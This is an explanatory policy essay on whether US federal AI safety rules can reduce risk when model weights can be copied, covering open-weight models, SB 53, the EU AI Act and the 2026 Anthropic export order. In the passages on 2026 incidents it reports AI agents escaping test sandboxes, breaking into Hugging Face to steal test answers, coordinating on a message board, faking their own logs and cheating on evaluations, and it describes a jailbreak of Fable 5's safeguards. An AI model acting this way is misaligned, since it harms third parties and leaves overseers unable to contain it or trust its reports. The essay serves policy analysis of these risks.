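# Whether federal AI safety regulation can reduce risk when model weights can be copied

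## Hosted models, open-weight models and the US rules in force

Federal AI safety regulation would be a set of national rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The rules might cover testing before release, protection against theft, the reporting of accidents, or the power to block a model's release. The United States has no such statute. Part of the dispute over whether it should have one is about copying. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. A rule that works on a company's own servers may do little once the file is public or stolen, or once a foreign rival has released a model that is nearly as good. Judging a national regime therefore requires knowing what evidence would show that it reduced harm, and how much control would remain after a model was copied.

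### Weights, training compute and fine-tuning

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. When a user types a request, the model converts the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and produces an answer piece by piece. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, explains in the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report that the weights determine what the output contains.

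To train a model, a developer usually starts with random weights, has the model predict the next piece of a text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The developer repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, which can occupy a large data centre for months. Copying the trained weights takes no longer than copying any other very large file, and running the model needs a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

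Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Lawmakers use it to decide which models a rule covers, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb, in which a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

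In 2024 NTIA's *Recommendations* accepted such counts as an initial filter but warned that they become outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had described the models of concern as having tens of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, fell below that threshold but beat the older Llama 2 70B, which was above it, on a number of benchmarks. The rule of thumb helps explain why. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion, so the two took nearly the same amount of computation, roughly 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. Training compute is therefore a better measure than size, though it also becomes less reliable as developers find more efficient methods.

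Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model its own record format. The same procedure can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can do either without asking the developer. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of models that stay on their servers, but they can inspect the examples first.

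### What a provider can do about misuse

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. It is not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private. Some American companies publish weights, but the most popular open-weight models come from China, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

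Suppose a developer learns that a criminal group is using its model to write code for breaking into hospital networks. If the model is hosted, the group's requests pass through the developer's servers. The developer can look for the same pattern in other accounts, ban those it finds, add a filter that blocks similar requests, and retrain the model to refuse them. If all this fails, it can withdraw the model, which ends everyone's access. None of these measures is certain to work, because the developer has to notice the misuse and a banned user may come back under another name, but the developer can try again when one fails.

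If the developer has published the weights, the group can run its copy on its own machines, where the developer can't see what it does. The developer may hear of the misuse only from the police or a security firm. It can then stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and release a safer version in the hope that users will drop the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests both steps in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Neither step affects the copies already in circulation, from which the group can strip the filters and refusals. If the developer also offers the model as a hosted service, it can ban the group there, but the group can switch to its own copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of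 misuse persistent and irreversible where a model has dangerous capabilities.

### The benefits of open weights

AISI does not conclude from this that developers should keep all weights private. It notes that an organisation can host an open-weight model itself, so no data goes back to the model's provider. The organisation can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for the computing power, and no provider can change or retire its copy. Open-weight models can also cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

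Some safety research requires examining a model's weights, so hosted access cannot replace open weights for this work. AISI's Model Transparency team does research of this kind. AISI adds that open weights let many more people probe a model for flaws, and that they reduce market concentration.

Competition was a major consideration in the American review. NTIA (2024) emphasised that small companies, nonprofits, researchers and individuals could build on models they could never afford to train. The agency drew on public comments, including some from Databricks, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also noted that large firms have used open-source software to set standards and entrench their dominance, and thought the same might happen in AI.

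Businesses want open-weight models. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French open-weight developer Mistral, told CNN that regulated industries such as finance are especially keen, partly because they can build cyber defences fitted to their own systems. A rule that restricted open weights would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

### Federal policy from 2024 to the August 2026 framework

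The 2023 Biden order had asked NTIA to weigh those costs against the risks. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* set out three options: restrict the publication of weights for some classes of model, monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. In July 2024 the agency chose monitoring. It considered marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible, and found too little evidence of it to justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule them out for later models.

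NTIA attached conditions to its advice. It wanted the government to pick specific risks, set measurable indicators and thresholds for each, and prepare responses in case a threshold was crossed. It also wanted audits of leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because what those models can do is a good guide to what open-weight models will do later. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity for most of this. It also said that a restriction works best before a capability appears in an open-weight model, since removing the capability afterwards may be impossible, and that any restriction's effectiveness depends heavily on other countries adopting similar rules.

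The Trump administration moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight models, arguing that businesses and universities around the world might adopt them as standards and that the United States should want those standards to be American. The plan left the decision to publish weights with the developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI made that decision for its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI designed and ran its own test, fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It judged that the model added no substantial danger and released it.

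Cyber capability then brought the government back to testing. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it limited access to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a sequence of steps:

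- Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask whether its model meets that description and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

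The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", which can come well before its public release. Press accounts often describe the period as running up to public release instead. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Models qualify on cyber capability alone, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The order does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models.

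The framework that put the order into effect introduced that distinction. White House officials presented it to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026 and had no plans to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported that day. People familiar with the framework told CNN that it covered only the most powerful closed models and left out open ones "at least for now".

Reports differ on whose open-weight models the White House review excludes. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) mentions models by US companies. So does *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), a 2026 report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By contrast, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested. The Standard's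 *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* attributes this account to Bloomberg.

The US government's AI risk review very probably excludes foreign open-weight models. Xinhua, citing US media, reports that the review covers only closed, proprietary American models with state-of-the-art cyber capability, which would exclude all open-weight models as well as closed foreign ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, by Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University (2026), also takes the exclusion to cover both Chinese and American open models. A firmer conclusion isn't possible because the reports rely on unnamed sources and the White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Xinhua's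 account leaves room for reviewing open-weight models later if their capabilities jump.

This is an odd fit with the problem of copying, because the government gets an early look at hosted models, which a provider could still withdraw, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall. There is still a case for starting with closed models, because they have consistently been the most capable in AISI's cyber tests, and reviewing them gives officials warning of what open-weight models may do some months later. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the voluntary approach at a conference, saying that formal regulation would stifle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported.

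### What binds developers in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for safety, or to get permission before releasing it or publishing its weights. General laws, such as those on computer crime and fraud, still apply to people who misuse a model, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases. The August review may not be voluntary in practice. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other government intervention.

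The newest federal instrument, an accord on frontier models, is also a promise. Trump and the heads or founders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026, but no Chinese developer did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration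 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Binding safety duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is over a hundred times the compute of either Llama model. All covered developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open-weight releases because it defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, but it does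 not give the state power to approve or block them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

The administration has tried to narrow what states can do. A December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic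 discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026. The approach in Congress has shifted, and a House bill still under revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

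## What a federal regime would have to show

A rule reduces risk if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes. If a year passes without an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, the rule may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. If attacks double, they might have tripled without the rule. Anyone who says that a federal regime works therefore has to explain, step by step, how it prevented harm that would otherwise have happened.

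### Four conditions and a formula

Four conditions have to hold. The harm has to pass through models that the rule reaches, and the measure that the rule requires has to stop it. The people it stops must not simply turn to a substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives them adequately the same capability. Finally, the rule's own costs must not outweigh the gain. Leaving costs aside for a moment, the conditions fit into one formula:

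harm averted = H × r × e × (1 − s)

- H is the harm to expect without the rule.
- r is the share of that harm that passes through covered models.
- e is the share of the harm passing through covered models that the required measure stops.
- s is the share of the stopped harm that users go on to cause anyway with a substitute. This move is called displacement.

Suppose that H is 100, r is 0.7 and e is 0.8. The rule reaches 70 units of harm and at first stops 56 of them. If s is 0.25, a quarter of the 56 comes back through substitutes and the rule averts 42. If s is 0.9, it averts 5.6. These numbers are illustrative.

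Because the terms multiply, improving one can help very little when another is bad. When displacement is heavy (s = 0.9), a perfect safeguard on the covered models (e = 1) would raise the harm averted only from 5.6 to 7. Lowering s to 0.8 instead would double the harm averted to 11.2.

Costs can be expressed in the same units, although comparing compliance work and delayed products with deaths or stolen data requires a value judgement. If the rule costs 10 units, it is clearly worth having at s = 0.25, breaks even at s = 1 − 10/56, or about 0.82, and does more harm than good at s = 0.9.

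Both s and marginal risk depend on how good the substitutes are. Some people who try a weak substitute will fail, and s includes only the harm that is still done. But s can also exceed 1, because someone who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded copy escapes the provider's monitoring and may do more harm than before.

Events in June 2026 suggest how displacement could happen. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around their safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 and advertised them as available across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release as a response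 to the order, which the department later reversed. The paper adds that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

This is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Z.ai must have trained its model well before the order, and most of the growth on OpenRouter came earlier too. The figures also count ordinary use, where price matters a great deal. A firm choosing a model for customer service may switch more or less readily than a criminal who needs working malware, and s depends on the criminal's behaviour.

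### Misuse by outsiders and harm caused by developers

Criminals can use a chatbot to cause harm, but a model can also do damage while its developer is training it, testing it or using it inside the company. Copying the weights affects these two problems very differently.

Copying raises s for misuse by outsiders, because every capable open-weight model, stolen file or foreign release is another substitute for the model the rule covers. But a copy on someone else's computer doesn't change what happens in a developer's own training run. For harm caused by a developer, s rises only if development itself moves, for instance because a company shifts its training abroad or loses business to a less careful rival that then runs the same risky experiments. If a foreign developer would have run those experiments anyway, its accidents don't count as displacement, because they were outside r from the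 start. If a tenth of the risky work moved and the other illustrative numbers stayed the same, the rule would avert about 50 of the 100 units.

Harm of this kind was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal test OpenAI ran that summer to measure how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models, set up to carry out a task over many steps by themselves, got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open-weight models, to get the answers to the test.

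Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The local news site Mission Local reports that a later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

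Other companies had similar accidents. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gone online during testing and attacked three organisations. MacCarthy reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got out through a testing contractor's configuration mistake and altered another company's internal systems. No outside criminal was using any of these models, and a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented any of the break-ins.

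MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Anyone who downloads such a model can run the same kind of test with as little care as they like, so once weights are public, accidents become as hard to control as misuse. A rule on the developer's own testing still covers the developer, but not the thousands of other people who now have the model.

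OpenAI's response gives some evidence about e. After the July breach it paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It cut many of the connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet but kept some, such as those for logging. In September another agent system, training in a supposedly offline environment, reached the web and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and resumed in October with internet access blocked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When the company set AI agents to attack the connections it had kept, they found weaknesses in almost every one.

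The first round of precautions wasn't enough, but the company could still strengthen them within weeks. This is an advantage over safeguards against misuse, because nobody could undo the improvement by downloading a copy of the model.

No law required either pause, and a federal rule reduces risk only if it leads companies to take precautions they would not have taken anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. It also describes "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. A statute that copied them would change little at OpenAI this year. It would matter more at developers that do less, and at OpenAI itself if competition later led it to relax its precautions. That is plausible,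 since KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many frontier developers are quietly weakening their commitments.

### The difficulty of measuring success

For the worst harms, a regulator can't tell whether a rule works by comparing the number of disasters before and after it. California's SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Suppose the chance of such an event were 5 percent a year and a rule cut it in half. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 77 percent without the rule and 88 percent with it. A regulator who saw five years without a catastrophe would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked, even though halving the risk would be a great success.

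There is also no good comparison group. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. These developers sell the same models nationwide, so people in a state without a safety law get whatever protection California's law produces. Less serious incidents are common enough to count, but the count also depends on how many incidents companies notice and report. A rise in reports after a new law might reflect more dangerous models or more candid companies.

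A regulator could instead gather evidence on each term of the formula. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, which bears on r. Testers could try to break the same safeguard before and after a developer changes it, which bears on e. Providers and security firms could track which tools banned groups take up next. This would be the most useful of the three, because it would give a rough value for s in the population that matters. Such evidence could show that a rule was failing and where, though it would not measure the harm averted.

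Supporters of the current state laws largely accept that this knowledge does not exist yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies produce evidence that policymakers can use later. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

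On this view, a disclosure law may avert little harm directly and still be worthwhile, because it helps lawmakers write a better rule later. That's a sensible aim for a young field. SB 53 can be judged within a few years by whether it reveals information the government would otherwise lack.

### What existing rules have changed

SB 53 has produced documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under both the California law and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally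 every three months. That gives the state at least some information about models the public can't see.

It is less clear how much these documents reduce risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no specific standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law makes developers disclose their intentions, but that demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance are needed. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been publishing their own safety frameworks since 2023, so some of these documents would exist without the law.

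Incident reporting has been a bigger disappointment. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain why it might not. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach arguably met parts of this definition, but it's doubtful that it met every part.

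The definition also makes reporting circular. Officials need the details of an incident to learn whether a model deceived anyone or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 entitles them to a report only after those questions have been answered. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so a federal statute that borrowed it would extend the problem nationwide.

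California's emergency office defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the statute, but in this incident a developer lost control of its models and another company was harmed as a result. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI let in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state will not publish its first anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

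The EU imposes broader duties and has more power to enforce them. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and mitigate the large-scale risks their models pose. The Commission says most of these developers have signed a code of practice, and that it has held regular technical talks with them about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

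The European Commission used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission sent developers of advanced models formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, so the legal duty to publish them had evidently not been enough.

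After the summer's accidents, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, so the European duty produced reports where California's arguably required none. But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, which is a reason to require monitoring as well.

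It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, and that officials may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the official's reading stands, the rules apply to a model in testing only after containment has failed. A federal law could avoid this problem by stating that it covers training and testing.

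China requires every public-facing generative AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that developers will comply with such a rule and that an industry can grow quickly under prior review. It is not evidence that the rule reduces harm, because the number of completed filings doesn't show how many models the agency turned away or how many became safer in the process. The rules also control content, so a developer may have to change a model for reasons unrelated to weapons or hacking.

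In all three places, the evidence shows that companies write frameworks, file forms and answer official questions, but not that harm has fallen. The accidents of 2026 happened when SB 53 was in force and the EU's duties were already binding, which is discouraging. But neither law specified how developers should contain a model in testing, and the EU could not yet enforce its duties when agents broke into Hugging Face, so the accidents do not show that a stronger rule would have failed too.

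### State capacity

A common objection is that governments don't have the people for this work. The Commission unit that enforces the AI Act against frontier developers had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 by 2030, and adds that independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the US government is also short of technical expertise. A shortage of inspectors lowers e in the formula, since a company may ignore a requirement that nobody checks.

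One reply is that a government can build capacity once it has a mandate. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it is setting up secure environments to test advanced models itself. Another reply is that outsiders can do much of the work. The METR and Redwood investigation, for example, established a good deal about how the agents had cooperated.

The same investigation also shows how a company can restrict outside investigators who have no legal powers. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. A federal law could give investigators access that a company could not narrow in this way, but it could not quickly increase the number of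 qualified people.

The objection is strongest against a regime in which officials must judge every frontier model before release, and much weaker against incident reporting. A small office can do useful work with incident reports if they are detailed and it can pass them to experts. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models, and they think the federal government is better placed to handle the reports that bear on national security. A modest federal reporting law is therefore one of the easier measures to justify on present evidence.

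### Weak tests and capture

Even a well-staffed agency needs something reliable to test. Training compute, the basis of SB 53's threshold, is an imperfect guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model, which almost certainly fell below that threshold, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Developers can also argue about what counts as training. If a company uses one model to generate training data for another, it isn't obvious whether that computation belongs in the total, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to leave it out.

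Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research, and regulating how those companies work. This approach suits harm caused by developers particularly well, because a company that spends billions on frontier research needs secure test environments whether or not the model being tested has crossed a compute threshold. It does less about misuse of models from small developers, whose spending would fall below the cutoff.

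Models also cheat on tests of behaviour. Arnold and Llerena report that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The Hugging Face breach was an attempt to steal test answers. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of what a model can do without cheating. Imperfect tests can still catch real faults. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. People outside OpenAI cannot tell how many other faults its tests missed.

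Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to do less risk assessment if the law requires them to report only what their assessments find and sets no minimum for those assessments. A federal reporting law would therefore also need to require a minimum of testing.

Another danger is capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. California's experience gives grounds for concern. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out both requirements. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the new law. The experts are also a small group who often change employers. One contributor to the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, another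 OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports.

But the industry has even more influence where there is no law, because companies then write their own rules and decide who may check them. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, yet in August 2026 the company asked California to require monitoring of models in training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It may have learned from the breach, and it may also see an advantage in making rivals pay for monitoring it already does. The monitoring would be useful either way, but legislators should be more careful about letting companies pick their own auditors and set the limits of an investigation, as OpenAI did in the summer.

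### Whether the costs outweigh the gain

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53 because the law demands so little. It argues that disclosure leaves developers free to experiment and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. Graylin and Rosenwasser favour more regulation but concede that heavy rules can entrench large firms. They blame Europe's near absence from frontier AI partly on over-regulation and partly on a shortage of venture capital, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. China's industry has grown quickly despite the country's filing system, but a system that works under Beijing's political control might be slower and more contentious in American courts.

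The most serious alleged harm of safety rules is to national security, because slowing American developers could let China overtake them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that skipping precautions might gain a few months, but AI capabilities spread too quickly for the lead to last, and the risks would remain. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

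This is a good reply to the claim that regulation forfeits a permanent advantage, though a lead of a few months can still matter in cyber defence. It is also a problem for supporters of regulation. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, people who want to misuse it will soon have a substitute, and s will be high for any rule that covers only American models. Rules on how American developers train and test their own models do not have this weakness, because a rival's progress does not make an American developer's sandbox less secure.

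## The power to test and block models

The strongest control a federal regime could have is the power to keep a model off the market or to make a company withdraw one. The US government has done this once, in June 2026, with two hosted models from Anthropic. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Several bills and drafts would give the power a firmer legal basis.

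### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

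Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

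On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter gave no details of the security problem, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

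According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

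Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it had tried, whereas the government's letter contained no evidence that anyone could check. If Anthropic is right, the order did almost nothing about this danger, since an attacker could get the same exploit from a model the order did not cover. Officials may have feared that the method would unlock more than Amazon had found. Anthropic answers that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

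The Commerce Department loosened the order in stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of partners with government approval. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

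By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions because the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

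Anthropic and several other technology companies also began drafting a common scale for rating how severe such bypasses are. One of its four criteria measures marginal risk, meaning how much more a user can do with the bypass than with existing tools. If officials had used this criterion in June and accepted Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would have scored low on it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

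US export rules normally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without first consulting the public. It has often done so for semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

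The legal difficulty is identifying what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the best candidate because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect few people besides Anthropic's foreign staff.

The model's answers might also count as technology, which the export rules define to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models rather than any particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help someone build.

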